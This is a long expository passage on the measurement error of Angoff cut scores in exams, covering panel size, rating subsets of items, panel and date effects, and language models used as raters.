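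The School Certificate panels had six to nine judges, and MacCann and Stanley calculated their errors from the first round, before any discussion. For the ten cuts, five in English and five in mathematics, the average standard errors ranged from 1.55 to 2.71 marks out of 100. The reported reliabilities and spreads of scores imply a standard error of measurement of about 4.2 marks in each subject. Only three of the ten cuts met the one-half rule, though most of the others came close. In some bands, the cuts also varied more from year to year than these errors would predict.

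Larger panels have come closer to Jaeger's standard. Jaeger and Keller-McNulty cite two 1984 studies that used panels of 20 to 30 judges to set cut scores for the National Teacher Examinations, a set of American tests for teachers. The errors in the cut scores were closer to one tenth of the measurement error than to one half. But both studies used an iterative form of the Angoff method, so the judges' final ratings may not have been independent.

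Kaftandjieva's data show that a larger panel does not always have a smaller error. She compared six related methods, in which judges assign items to levels of language ability, on tests with 7, 10 and 13 judges. The seven judges of a Finnish listening test agreed most, with an intraclass correlation of 0.69. The 13 judges of a Swedish grammar test agreed least, at 0.30, which she blamed on ineffective training. Some of their cut scores were 26 points apart on a 39-point test. None of the six methods met the one-quarter rule on average, although four met the one-half rule.

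The five language models that rated the Emirates exam had a standard error of only 1.28 points. By the same formula, two such models would satisfy the one-half rule and seven the one-quarter rule. But Kassab and colleagues warn that the models may have agreed partly because their training data and designs were similar. If the models share their errors, adding more of them to a panel will reduce the calculated error without making the cut more dependable. The researchers also ran each model only once, so they could not measure how much its ratings would change from run to run.

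### Why the advice runs from 5 judges to 87

George and colleagues list recommendations of 5 to 10 judges, 10 to 15, and 5 to 30, along with Cizek's advice to use as many as resources permit. Kaftandjieva cites a 1982 manual by Livingston and Zieky for an absolute minimum of five. At the other extreme, Shulruf and colleagues report Jaeger's calculation that at least 87 randomly chosen judges are needed for a 95% probability that the error does not exceed one item.

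Jaeger's figure of 87 judges implies how much he must have expected judges to differ. With a normal distribution, 95% of panels fall within 1.96 standard errors of the average, so a tolerance of one item requires a standard error of 1 / 1.96 = 0.51 items. Multiplying by √87 gives a standard deviation of about 4.8 items for individual judges' cuts, which is not unusually large. The faculty judges in the Emirates had a standard deviation of 8.8 items, and the same tolerance would require 301 of them.

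The number is high because one item is such a small error to allow. The required panel shrinks with the square of the tolerance, so the same judges would give very different answers:

| Largest error allowed, with 95% probability | Judges needed if their cuts have a standard deviation of 4.8 items |
|---|---|
| 1 item | 87 |
| 2 items | 22 |
| 3 items | 10 |
| 4 items | 6 |

This table covers almost the whole range of published advice, even if everyone agrees about how judges behave. One person may recommend six judges and another 87 only because they disagree about whether a difference of four items in the cut score matters.

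Real differences between groups of judges widen the range further. For a standard error of two percentage points, three judges would be enough if they varied as little as Verhoeven's graduates. Liverpool needed ten judges before discussion, and the Emirates school would need 14. An organiser who copies a panel size from another exam assumes that the new judges will agree as closely as that exam's judges did.

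Even when judges within a panel differ little, another panel may set a very different cut score. By the same calculation, three of the Malaysian dental lecturers would have been plenty for the multiple-choice items, but their two panels of six set cut scores more than 16 points apart.

### Testing the advice to use 15 judges

Shulruf and colleagues also used their 4,900 simulated panels to look for the best panel size. The panels had 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50 or 80 judges and rated tests of the same seven lengths, with 100 panels for each combination.

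On tests of ten items or fewer, the cut scores came closer to the true value as panels grew to about 30 judges. On longer tests, Shulruf and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 15 to 20 judges. They recommend about 15 judges for a test of 80 or more items, and at least 20 judges for a test of fewer than 15 items.

The faculty data support the idea that short tests need more judges. Fifteen faculty judges rating 80 items would have a standard error of 1.92 points. A ten-item test would need 20 judges to reach the same error.

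The number 15 has weaker support. Nobody knew how much stringency and accuracy each affect real judges, so Shulruf and colleagues put both on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. Because the results are not in percentage points, they cannot show whether 15 judges leave an error of one point or four. With the faculty's variance components, 15 judges would satisfy the one-half rule but not the one-third or one-quarter rule. If the judges differed twice as much in stringency, the error on an 80-item test would be 3.8 points, and 15 judges would not meet even the one-half rule.

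The apparent levelling off is not a good reason to stop at 15 either. Doubling a panel of independent judges reduces the standard error by 29% on a test of any length. With the faculty judges and 80 items, going from 15 judges to 30 would reduce it from 1.92 to 1.36 points. Whether that is worth the expense depends on the tolerance.

A longer test can't make up for a small panel, because a strict judge will usually be strict on the added items too. If the 15 judges rated 800 items instead of 80, the standard error would fall by only 0.04 points, whereas adding five judges and keeping the original 80 items would lower it by 0.26 points.

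## Deciding how many items the judges must rate

Because nearly all the error in the Emirates cut came from differences in how strict the judges were, the ten judges could probably have rated far fewer than 120 items. The number needed depends on whether the cut applies only to this exam or also to items the judges never saw.

### Fixed items and sampled items

If the school uses the cut score only for this exam, the basic formula applies, and differences among the items add nothing to the error.

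Now suppose the items stand for a larger domain. A licensing board might own a bank of 2,000 items, ask a panel to rate 40 of them and apply the resulting percentage to the whole bank. Another panel could have received a different 40, and a harder selection would have given a lower cut. The error variance then gains a third part:

item variance / number of items

With ten judges like the faculty, the standard errors in percentage points are:

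| Items rated | Cut applies only to these items | Items stand for a larger domain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.71 | 3.64 |
| 40 | 2.41 | 2.69 |
| 120 | 2.33 | 2.44 |

With 120 items, the error is about the same whether or not the items are treated as a sample. With ten, it is a third larger if they are. Recruiting more judges does not reduce the part of the error that comes from the items, so even an unlimited panel would have an error of 2.43 points if it rated only ten items from the domain.

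The item part may be larger than this. Kassab and colleagues report a standard deviation of 10.92 points for the item averages. If that figure is right, the item variance is about 98 and the ten-item error is 4.15 points.

### Which item differences count as error

In their 2019 article on the item effect, Clauser and colleagues argue that item variance combines real differences in difficulty with judges' mistakes about difficulty. Only the mistakes add error to the cut score, provided the cut score follows the test's real difficulty.

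A test might have two versions, called forms, with borderline examinees scoring 70% on form A and 60% on form B. An accurate panel would set cuts of 70% and 60%, which would represent the same standard. A panel that overestimated how well borderline examinees would do on several form A items might set that form's cut at 75%, a stricter standard.

Testing programmes often avoid convening a panel for every form by equating the forms, which means using examinees' results to work out which scores on two forms are equivalent. If form B is ten points harder than form A, equating converts a correct cut of 70% on form A to 60% on form B. But if the judges mistakenly set the cut at 75%, equating converts it to 65%, and the cut on every later form will also be five points too high. Equating adjusts for differences in difficulty but does not correct the judges' mistakes about the original items, so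 a programme that plans to equate for years has good reason to have its first panel rate many items.

A programme that applied form A's 70% to form B would have the opposite problem, because it would have to count real differences in difficulty as error too. Even if its judges were perfectly accurate, the cut would be ten points too high for form B, which is harder.

Some organisations draw a different set of items from a bank for each examinee. They can set each examinee's cut score by adding up the Angoff ratings of the items drawn, so the cut score varies between examinees. Coscarelli, Barrett and colleagues consider such a "bouncing score" statistically defensible but expect political and perhaps legal difficulties. This method also depends on the judges rating each item's difficulty accurately.

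By a rough estimate, three quarters of the item variance in the faculty data is error. The judges' item averages correlate 0.437 with the students' results, so real difficulty accounts for about 19% of the variance in those averages. Subtracting that amount from the item variance of 58.94 leaves about 44. If only this part counts as error, the standard error is 3.42 points with ten items and 2.41 with 120, close to the figures for a larger domain.

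The estimate is rough, partly because the results come from the whole class. It also assumes that ratings are accurate if they correlate with item difficulty. If judges ranked the items correctly but underestimated how much their difficulty varied, some of the remaining 19% would also be error.

Clauser and colleagues made their own estimates with two analyses. One used the ratings as probabilities, and the other used item response theory, a family of statistical models that puts examinees' ability and items' difficulty on one scale, called theta. On that scale, a rating of 80% on an easy item and 40% on a hard one can imply the same borderline ability. The results differed somewhat, but both analyses showed that ignoring the item variance altogether is a mistake.

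Convening a new panel for each form may not be a good substitute for equating, even when few examinees have taken the items. *Comparing small sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut scores* (2020) cites evidence that difficulty estimates from fewer than ten examinees can correlate better with the items' actual difficulty than experts' estimates do.

### Rating only part of a test

Ferdous and Plake (2005) suggested in *The Use of Subsets of Test Questions in an Angoff Standard-Setting Method* that judges may need to rate only half of a test. Their 2003 conference version used three sets of ratings. Two came from a medical certification programme, with ten judges each, and one came from a certification for financial analysts, with 33 judges.

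Later studies reached similar figures. Smith (2011), in *Using Stratified Item Selection to Reduce the Number of Items Rated*, took subsets of items from 30 tests and matched each subset to its full test in content, difficulty and discrimination (how well an item separates strong examinees from weak ones). Half the items gave a cut within one standard error of the full-test cut, but 70% were needed to get within one percentage point. Kannan, Sgammato and colleagues (2015) applied generalizability theory to the same question in *Evaluating the Consistency of Angoff-Based Cut Scores Using Subsets of Items*. *Comparison of Passing Scores Determined by The Angoff Method* (Kara and Cetin, 2020) reports that the 2015 study found about 45 items were enough for a test of about 100.

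In their experiment, Kara and Cetin had 28 academics and mathematics teachers rate 40 items from Turkish school placement tests. The cut score was 45.1%, with a standard error of 2.58 points. They then drew 1,000 subsets of items at each of four sizes, using four selection methods, and calculated a cut score from each subset. They accepted a subset size if at least 95% of its cut scores fell within one standard error of the full-test cut score.

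| How they chose half the items | Typical distance from the full-test cut (points) | Subsets within one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.51 | 91.5% |
| Matched on content | 1.37 | 95.0% |
| Matched on difficulty | 1.43 | 93.5% |
| Matched on both | 1.44 | 93.0% |

Only matching on content met the 95% criterion with half the items, so Kara and Cetin recommend it. The other methods needed 70% of the items. But the advantage is tiny. Combining each distance with the judges' error of 2.58 points gives a total error of 2.92 points for content-matched halves and 2.99 for random ones. Both Kannan's team and Ferdous and Plake had found matching on both content and difficulty more effective. Kara and Cetin's test was poorly suited to detecting that benefit, since its items were all fairly hard and some combinations of content and difficulty contained only one or two items.

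The criterion is also easier to meet when judges disagree, because their disagreement increases the standard error. If the Turkish judges' cut scores had varied half as much, with the same item averages, even a subset of 70% of the items would have failed the criterion under all four methods. An organiser should therefore choose a tolerance in points before deciding how many items to leave out.

For a random subset, the error variance that comes from which items are left out is easy to calculate:

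item variance × (1 / items rated − 1 / items on the test)

If the Emirates judges rated a random 60 of their 120 items, sampling the items would add 0.49 to the error variance. The judge-by-item part would also grow by 0.17, because the panel would give half as many ratings. Halving the judges' work would therefore raise the standard error only slightly, from 2.33 to 2.47 points.

A fixed percentage is a poor rule for tests of different lengths. Suppose an organiser wants the subset's cut to fall within one point of the full-test cut 95% of the time. If the item averages vary as the faculty's components imply, the panel must rate 36 items of a 40-item test (90%), 87 of a 120-item test (73%) or 152 of a 300-item test (51%). In Smith's study, test length did not significantly predict how well subsets worked, but the 30 tests may not have varied enough in length to show an effect.

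A badly matched subset can change the cut score substantially. Kara and Cetin's random subsets of 12 items gave cuts from 38.4% to 52.9%, although the same judges had provided all the ratings. Software can make a good match more likely. In automated test assembly, a program selects items to build a shorter, equivalent form. Hess, Guille and colleagues (2008) used this approach on three medical exams of about 200 items each and concluded that it may be feasible.

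These studies took subsets from existing ratings, so they could not show whether judges behave differently when they see only half a test. Buckendahl, Ferdous and Gerrow (2010) tested this with real panels for Canada's dental licensing exam in *Recommending cut scores with a subset of items*. Eighteen judges rated all 300 items, and 17 rated a random 150 that the researchers had not matched on content or difficulty. For each item, judges answered yes or no to whether a borderline examinee would get it right.

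After two rounds, the full panel set a cut score of 214.1 items. The other panel's cut score, doubled to fit the full exam, was 204.4. In a group of 550 candidates, the higher cut score would have failed 10.5% and the lower one 5.6%, a difference of about 27 people.

The subset happened to be harder. Candidates' average score on it, doubled, was about three items lower than their average on the full exam, which could explain roughly a third of the 9.7-item gap between the two panels' cuts. Chance differences between the judges could explain the rest. The spread of the judges' cuts implies a standard error of about 5.5 items for the difference between the panels, so the gap is not clear evidence that rating half the test changed the result.

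Buckendahl and colleagues also had both panels set a cut score for the full exam using the Bookmark method, in which judges mark a place in a booklet of items arranged from easiest to hardest. The panel that had rated half the items was now slightly stricter by the mean but more lenient by the median. The researchers advised against relying on the half-test cut alone for dental licensing, where a mistake could put patients at risk. Rating half the items could have shortened the exercise from two days to one.

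Grouping items of similar difficulty is one way to make the judges' work easier without dropping any items. In a trial for a national fourth-grade mathematics test, six of the twelve judges, chosen at random, received the items already grouped. Their average ratings varied less from item to item, but their cut scores were not consistently more stable. The standard errors for three achievement levels were 1.3, 1.8 and 1.6 points with grouping and about 1.7 at every level without it. With six judges in each condition, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

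### Giving different items to different judges

An organiser can also divide the test among the judges, so that each rates only part of it but the panel covers every item. For the Emirates exam and ten judges, the expected errors are:

| Design | Items per judge | Standard error of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates every item | 120 | 2.33 |
| Everyone rates the same random half | 60 | 2.47 |
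| Two groups of five rate different halves | 60 | 2.37 |
| Each judge rates a different tenth | 12 | 2.65 |

Two groups rating different halves give a smaller error than ten judges rating the same half because every item gets rated. Even the last design, with a tenth of the work, raises the error by only 0.32 points. These figures assume that the organiser assigns both items and judges at random.

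The drawback is that the organiser learns much less about individual judges and items. When a judge rates 12 items that nobody else rates, a high average could mean a strict judge or an easy set. The uncertainty in a judge's stringency would be about 4.7 points, compared with 1.3 when everyone rates all 120 items. The typical error in an item's average also rises, from 5.1 points with ten judges per item to 7.2 with five, which would be a problem for a programme that wanted to build new forms from those ratings.

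Partial overlap preserves some of this information. In a balanced incomplete block design, the organiser divides the items into blocks and assigns them to judges so that every pair of blocks shares the same number of judges. Kara and Cetin suggest studying this design.

Dividing the items by specialism might make the ratings more accurate, since judges tend to give unfamiliar items lower ratings. Clauser and Hambleton (2014) concluded that requiring every judge to rate every item can therefore lower the cut score. *Examination of the Application of Item Response Theory* (2013), a dissertation on the Angoff method, tested letting judges skip unfamiliar items. However, a judge who skips mostly hard items will have a higher average. Converting each rating to an ability level on the theta scale corrects for this but requires results from real examinees. In the dissertation, the theta-based method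 removed the bias from making all judges rate all items but did not produce more reliable cut scores.

Specialist groups can also be small. The Emirates panel had four biochemists, two molecular and cell biologists, two pharmacologists and two lecturers in biomedical sciences. If the exam had four equal parts and each group rated only its own, the standard error would be about 2.55 points. Two strict pharmacologists would raise the cut for the pharmacology part, with no other judges to balance them.

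### Another judge or more items

When the cut score applies only to the rated items, adding judges is better than adding items, because the error of ten faculty judges would be at least 2.29 points no matter how many items they rated.

When the items are a sample from a larger domain, the organiser can compare two parts of the error variance: judge variance divided by the number of judges, and item variance divided by the number of items. If ratings are the only expense, the organiser should add judges when the first part is larger and items when the second is. Adding 10% more of either takes the same number of extra ratings and reduces the judge-by-item part equally, so the choice depends only on the other two parts.

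For ten judges like the faculty, the two parts are equal at about 11 items. This table shows the effect of doubling either number:

| Items rated by ten judges | Standard error | With twice the items | With twice the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.64 | 3.04 | 3.09 |
| 40 | 2.69 | 2.50 | 2.09 |
| 120 | 2.44 | 2.37 | 1.79 |

Adding items is therefore worthwhile mainly when a panel rates only a few items that must represent a broad domain, as might happen with a short set of tasks for evaluating an AI model. On an ordinary exam with dozens of items, adding judges is more worthwhile.

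An organiser can pay for more judges by asking each to rate fewer items. If recruiting and training a judge costs as much as having one rate 60 items, the budget for ten judges rating all 120 items would also cover 15 judges rating a random 60. This would lower the standard error of the exam's cut score from 2.33 to 2.06 points. With 30 items, the budget would cover 20 judges, but the error would be slightly higher, at 2.11. With ten items, the budget would cover 25 judges, and the error would rise to 2.89.

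## Testing whether another panel or a later date gives the same cut

The standard errors calculated so far leave out anything that affects all the judges at once, such as their trainer or a dominant colleague. Recruiting more judges doesn't solve this, because the school still has only one panel. To measure these effects, an organiser needs a second panel, or the same judges on another date.

### What one panel's ratings leave out

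When there are several panels, each judge's cut has three parts:

judge's cut = average over all panels + panel shift + judge's own deviation

The panel shift is the same for every judge on a panel. An analyst measures how much the judges differ by subtracting the panel's average from each judge's cut. The shift cancels out because both numbers include it.

Data from several panels make it possible to estimate the variance of the shift and include it in the error:

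error variance = panel variance / number of panels + judge variance / number of judges + judge-by-item variance / (number of judges × number of items)

The number of judges here is the total across all panels. With a single panel, the first part equals the whole panel variance, and adding judges or items does not reduce it.

Most panels meet only once, so the effect of the date is mixed up with the panel shift. Clauser and colleagues, who compared three panels in each of six exercises, treat the two as one source of error, which they describe as often hidden. Separating them requires the same judges to rate again. For one panel that meets on several dates, the formula becomes:

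error variance = panel variance + occasion variance / number of dates + judge variance / number of judges + judge-by-occasion variance / (number of judges × number of dates) + judge-by-item variance / (number of judges × number of items)

Occasion variance comes from changes that affect the whole panel, such as all the judges expecting less after a year of poor results. Judge-by-occasion variance comes from individual judges becoming stricter or more lenient, and these changes partly cancel out.

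### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Another way to describe the panel shift is as a correlation, ρ (rho), between the cuts of judges on the same panel. It equals the panel variance divided by the total variance of judges' cuts across all panels. If that total variance is σ², the average of n judges has this variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Independent judges would have a variance of σ² / n. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

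effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of judges is 10 / 1.9, or 5.3. A correlation that would be easy to overlook therefore nearly halves the effective size of the panel.

The Emirates school had only one faculty panel, so its ρ is unknown. The table shows results for several values of ρ, with the spread of the ten judges' cuts held at its observed value.

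| ρ | Ten judges are worth | Standard error with 10 judges | 30 judges are worth | Standard error with 30 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.33 | 30 | 1.35 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 2.88 | 12.2 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 3.39 | 7.7 | 2.80 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.36 | 4.4 | 3.93 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1 / ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most five independent judges, and tripling the panel from 10 to 30 would reduce the error by only a tenth.

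Dividing judges among several panels gives a more precise cut score than putting them all on one. With a correlation of 0.1 between judges on the same panel, 30 judges would give a standard error of 1.96 points on three panels, compared with 2.80 on one. Ten judges would give 2.91 points on two panels of five, compared with 3.39 on one. This gain depends on each panel having its own training and discussion.

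The two panels of Malaysian dental lecturers are an extreme case. Their multiple-choice cuts differed by 16.5 points, although the spread within each panel was small. Taken at face value, these figures imply a ρ of about 0.94, at which six judges would provide little more information than one. Two panels are far too few to estimate ρ well, but the usual formula would have given each panel a standard error of at most 1.2 points.

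### Studies that compared panels

The most reassuring figures come from the Praxis tests, which many American states use to license teachers. Each state used to convene its own panel, and passing scores for the same test sometimes varied widely between states. Tannenbaum (2011), in *Setting Standards on The Praxis Series™ Tests*, describes a newer design in which two panels of up to 25 educators, drawn from the same group of states, each recommend a cut for the same test. Across 16 tests, the two panels' cuts differed by an average of 2.6 points, with differences ranging from 0.9 to 4.3.

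Tannenbaum reports half the gap between the two panels' cuts on each test as the standard error, which averages 1.29 points. This is the error of the two panels' combined cut, so the error for a single panel should be larger. If cuts are normally distributed and vary about equally on all 16 tests, the average gap implies a standard error of about 2.3 points for a single panel.

He also uses a published rule that a standard error below 2.5 means other panels would recommend comparable scores. All 16 tests met it, but two panels can meet it with cut scores almost five points apart. Even if a single panel's true standard error were three points, a pair of panels would meet the rule about three times out of four.

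The Praxis panels also had a lot in common, because Tannenbaum wanted only the educators to vary. The first panel wrote the description of the borderline teacher, and the second had to adopt it, adding only examples of what each statement meant. The same researcher led both panels, often within the same week, and could tell the second how the first had arrived at its description. Tannenbaum's figures are therefore good evidence about replacing the people who apply an agreed standard, but they leave out the differences that could arise if each panel wrote its own description.

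Tannenbaum and Kannan (2015), in *Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments*, asked whether both item ratings and passing scores replicate across panels. Checking both matters because two panels can disagree about which items are hard and still arrive at the same passing score. Their scores might then differ on another selection of items.

In an earlier study by Norcini and Shea (1992), different groups of experts set the same standard for the same test material, according to the summary in *Is an Angoff Standard an Indication of Minimal Competence of Examinees* (Verheggen, Muijtjens and colleagues, 2008).

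The large panel effects that Clauser and colleagues found in four of their six exercises are less reassuring. They used three panels per exercise, which is more than the Praxis studies used but still very few. If panels' cuts are normally distributed, the variance estimated from three panels will be less than a quarter of its true value in about 22% of exercises. The negligible effects in the other two exercises may therefore be due to chance, and the size of each of the four large effects is uncertain too.

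In the Canadian study *Recommending a Passing Score on the National Assessment Collaboration (NAC) Examination*, Hambleton and De Champlain (2013) divided 18 physicians into two panels of nine, matched on gender, region, ethnicity, specialty and experience. The physicians trained together, then worked in separate rooms with different facilitators. On 22 multiple-choice items about treatment, the panels' first cuts were 50.2% and 55.3%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. Each panel then saw how many candidates had answered each item correctly and discussed its ratings. After this, the final cuts were 51.1% and 53.2%, a gap of 2.1 points.

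The panels did not talk to each other between rounds, so the shared item statistics probably helped to bring their cut scores closer. A panel that saw results from a weaker or stronger group of candidates might have moved to a different cut score. The smaller gap is evidence that two panels with the same data will agree, but it is little evidence that a panel meeting next year with new data would agree with them. Shulruf and colleagues cite a study in which discussion without test results made judges' estimates more alike but no closer to examinees' actual performance.

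Here are the gaps from these and earlier studies, in percentage points except for Praxis, where they are in points on the tests.

| Study | Judges on each panel | Gap between cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum, 16 tests | Up to 25 | 2.6 on average |
| Hambleton and De Champlain, first ratings | 9 | 5.1 |
| Hambleton and De Champlain, final ratings | 9 | 2.1 |
| Buckendahl and colleagues, full test against half | 18 and 17 | 3.2 |
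| *Standard setting anchor statements*, two tests | 7 and 8 | 6.2 and 1.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, multiple-choice | 6 | 16.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, short-answer | 6 | 4.7 |

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from panel size. Large panels average out more of the differences between judges, so their cuts should be closer together even if the panel shift is just as large. The studies also differed in what their panels had in common. The Praxis panels had the same facilitator and description, and the Canadian panels had the same training and item statistics. The dental lecturers had the same training but different moderators.

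Two panels may also appear to set "the same" cut only because the study was too small to detect a difference. With two panels of ten judges like the Emirates faculty, the choice of judges alone gives the gap between the cuts a standard error of 3.3 points, so the gap would have to reach about seven points to be statistically significant. If ρ were 0.1, a study of that size would find a significant difference only about one time in seven. Studies that find no significant difference should therefore also report the gap and its uncertainty.

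When two panels disagree, Hambleton and De Champlain suggest asking the judges why before averaging the cuts. One facilitator may have pushed for a higher standard, or one or two judges may have swayed the rest.

### The same judges on another date

Verheggen and colleagues had 13 psychiatry registrars (doctors training as specialists) rate two sets of 60 items six months apart. The researchers chose comparable sets from a bank of 740 items for a medical school's psychiatry exam. The registrars had to answer each item as well as rate it, without an answer key.

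On average, judges rated items about nine points higher when they knew the answer. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a line to each judge's ratings on each occasion. They defined the judge's stringency as the line's predicted rating for items the judge had answered correctly.

The panel's average stringency was 55.7% on the first occasion and 53.7% on the second, but individual judges changed much more. The table lists the five who changed most and, for comparison, the most lenient judge and the two who changed least.

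| Judge | First set | Second set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 57.92 | 39.27 | −18.65 |
| 10 | 66.97 | 52.08 | −14.89 |
| 8 | 56.25 | 69.28 | +13.03 |
| 4 | 56.22 | 43.20 | −13.02 |
| 1 | 48.02 | 35.12 | −12.90 |
| 6 | 26.71 | 21.53 | −5.18 |
| 11 | 69.94 | 68.93 | −1.01 |
| 5 | 57.67 | 56.94 | −0.73 |

Judges 8 and 12 were within two points of each other on the first set, but six months later Judge 8 was 30 points stricter. The average stringency of a panel of Judges 1, 4, 10 and 12 would have fallen from 57% to 42%.

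Across all the judges, the variance in stringency was 135.14 between judges and 48.63 within judges over time. The consistency of stringency is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

135.14 / (135.14 + 48.63) = 0.74

This value is roughly the correlation to expect between judges' stringency on two dates. It depends heavily on Judge 6, who was extremely lenient both times. The researchers saw no sign that this judge had misunderstood the task, and kept the ratings. They also report variances with Judge 6 excluded, 56.0 and 51.6, which give a consistency of only 0.52. About half the variance in the other 12 judges' stringency on a given date therefore came from lasting differences between them, and the rest from differences that changed between dates.

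If the same 13 judges returned on many dates, their average stringency would have a standard error of √(48.63 / 13), or 1.9 points. With 13 new judges each time, it would be √(183.77 / 13), or 3.8 points. An organiser who wants a stable standard from year to year can therefore keep the same judges, but the standard will depend partly on which judges were chosen.

The usual formula already allows for judges who change independently of each other, because the judge variance from a single session includes both a judge's lasting strictness and any strictness specific to that date. The formula leaves out changes that all the judges share. In this study, independent changes would typically move the panel's average by 2.7 points between occasions, and it moved by 2.1. There is no sign of a shared drift, although one pair of dates is weak evidence that it never happens.

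The items changed along with the date, so they may account for some of the movement. A judge who knows a lot about addiction might give higher ratings to a set with many addiction items. If judges disagreed about individual items as much as the Emirates faculty did, the choice of 60 items would add a variance of about 209.50 / 60, or 3.5, to each judge's average. Estimating stringency from a fitted line would add a little more. Both together are still small compared with 48.63, so most of the movement probably came from the judges, unless the two sets covered noticeably different topics.

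A change in a judge's stringency is also not quite the same as a change in their cut. Judge 4 rated known items 28 points above unknown ones on the first occasion but only five points above them on the second. If Judge 4 answered 70% of the items correctly both times, their cut fell by only about six points, less than half the drop in stringency.

When judges rate the same items twice, differences between items don't affect the comparison. George and colleagues found retest correlations of 0.59 to 0.74 in their psychiatry study, much lower than the 0.95 to 0.98 they cite from Wayne and colleagues.

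Even the lower correlations can occur with a stable cut. Suppose a judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and a retest correlation of 0.65. The judge would typically change the rating of a single item by 12.5 points. If those changes were unrelated from item to item, the average over 50 items would typically change by only 1.8 points. Because a correlation does not detect a uniform change in stringency, a retest study should also report each judge's cut on both dates.

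Judges appear steadier over very short periods. Verheggen and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Norcini's group in which judges gave matched sets of items the same average ratings before, during and after a meeting.

Practice can also change how a panel works. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, a panel set standards for two mock versions of the Korean nursing licensing exam. In the first round for each exam, the judges' ratings had a standard deviation of more than 20 points on 36 items of the first exam but only three items of the second. The judges may have become better at the task, or they may have come to think alike. If they came to think alike, the calculated error would shrink from one exam to the next while ρ grew, and a new panel might still set a different cut.

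### Language models as a second panel

The five language models that rated the Emirates exam are something like a second panel. Kassab and colleagues gave each model the questions with their correct answers, the students' previous grades and slides on the Angoff method. They asked it to act as a faculty expert and estimate the percentage of minimally competent students who would answer each question correctly.

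| Model | Cut (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT | 66.18 |
| Claude | 66.68 |
| Grok | 67.79 |
| MedGemma | 71.88 |
| DeepSeek | 72.15 |
| Mean of the models | 68.94 |
| Mean of the ten faculty judges | 69.13 |

The two panels' cuts were 0.19 points apart, and after the school's usual adjustment all 73 students had the same result under both. Such a small gap was partly luck, because the spread of the judges' and models' cuts gives the difference between the panels a standard error of about 2.7 points. Two independent panels would land this close only about 6% of the time. The panels were also not fully independent, because the faculty had seen the same grades and learned the same definition of a minimally competent student. Kassab and colleagues accept that the grades may have drawn the two cuts together.

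The panels' totals matched, but the panels disagreed about individual questions. The study gives a 95% confidence interval of −2.21 to 2.91 points for the average difference between the panels over the 120 questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points for the difference on a single question. Together with the reported spread of each panel's ratings, that standard deviation implies a correlation of only about 0.27 between the faculty's and the models' average ratings of each question.

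The models could be right where they differ from the faculty. Their averages correlated at 0.552 with the percentage of students who answered each question correctly, compared with 0.437 for the faculty. The study did not test whether the difference was statistically significant, and the percentages again cover the whole class. Whichever panel was more accurate, their cuts should not be expected to match as closely on a shorter exam. If the school had used a random 12 of these questions, the two cuts would typically have differed by about four points.

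The models' lower standard error of 1.28 points is also imprecise, because it comes from only five models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.7 points, which includes the faculty's 2.33.

More seriously, the models may share errors because they were trained similarly, and shared errors have the same effect as a panel shift. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.32, the five models would be as precise as 2.2 independent judges. Their true standard error would then be about 2.3 points, no smaller than that of ten independent faculty judges.

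Evidence from other tasks makes such a correlation plausible. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human ratings of answers in eight Indian languages. When rating whether the language was acceptable, models correlated with each other at 0.356 and people with each other at 0.357, but models correlated with people at only 0.207. When rating whether the response met the requirements of the task, which can be checked, models correlated with people at 0.418, much closer to the 0.474 between people.

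An Angoff rating falls between these two kinds of judgement. Exam results can show how hard a question is, but there is no answer key for who counts as minimally competent. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that averaging more models moved the result towards the models' shared judgement, which differed from the judgement people shared.

The models described the minimally competent student differently. GPT and Claude described someone with basic knowledge who struggles with harder reasoning, while DeepSeek picked out students whose grades were near the pass mark. MedGemma worked from the difficulty of the questions and did not describe a student. These differences may not mean that the five models formed independent opinions, because the researchers asked for the descriptions after the models had given their ratings, and a model's explanation of its own answer may not match how it produced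 that answer.

With a single run per model, the spread between models already includes random differences between runs, just as the spread between judges on a single date includes each judge's individual changes. These differences may have little effect on the cut. If a model's rating of each question varied independently by ten points from run to run, its average over 120 questions would vary by only 0.9 points. The average would vary more if a model that started a run with high ratings stayed high throughout, but detecting this would require repeated runs.

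In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured run-to-run consistency by having two inexpensive OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict for that question. These differences were concentrated in certain questions. The median rate per question was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but in 28% of cases more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50.

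These numbers do not apply directly to Angoff ratings. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, where a slight change can reverse the verdict, and newer models may be more consistent. His test of prompt wording is more relevant to the 1.28 points. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of cases. Kassab and colleagues gave all five models the same wording, so the spread between their cuts does not include any effect that wording had on all of them.

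The exercise would be difficult to repeat exactly because the article is inconsistent about which models took part. It calls the OpenAI model GPT-5.2 in the results and GPT-5.4 in the methods, and one table lists Med-PaLM 2 instead of MedGemma. The researchers also used the default settings of public services, which the providers can change at any time.

A better test would run each model several times with several versions of the prompt, and treat the prompts like occasions in the error formula. Suppose the choice of wording moved all the models' cuts together, with a standard deviation of two points. With one prompt, the five models' standard error would be √(1.28² + 2²), or 2.4 points. Averaging over four prompts would lower it to about 1.6, but would not reduce errors the models share because of their training.

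## Checking whether one judge's ratings fit together

A judge's ratings can also be inconsistent within a single session. Suppose a judge gives the borderline examinee an 80% chance of answering a hard item correctly and a 40% chance on a much easier one. Hardly any examinee would have those chances, but the two ratings average 60%, so the judge's cut score looks normal.

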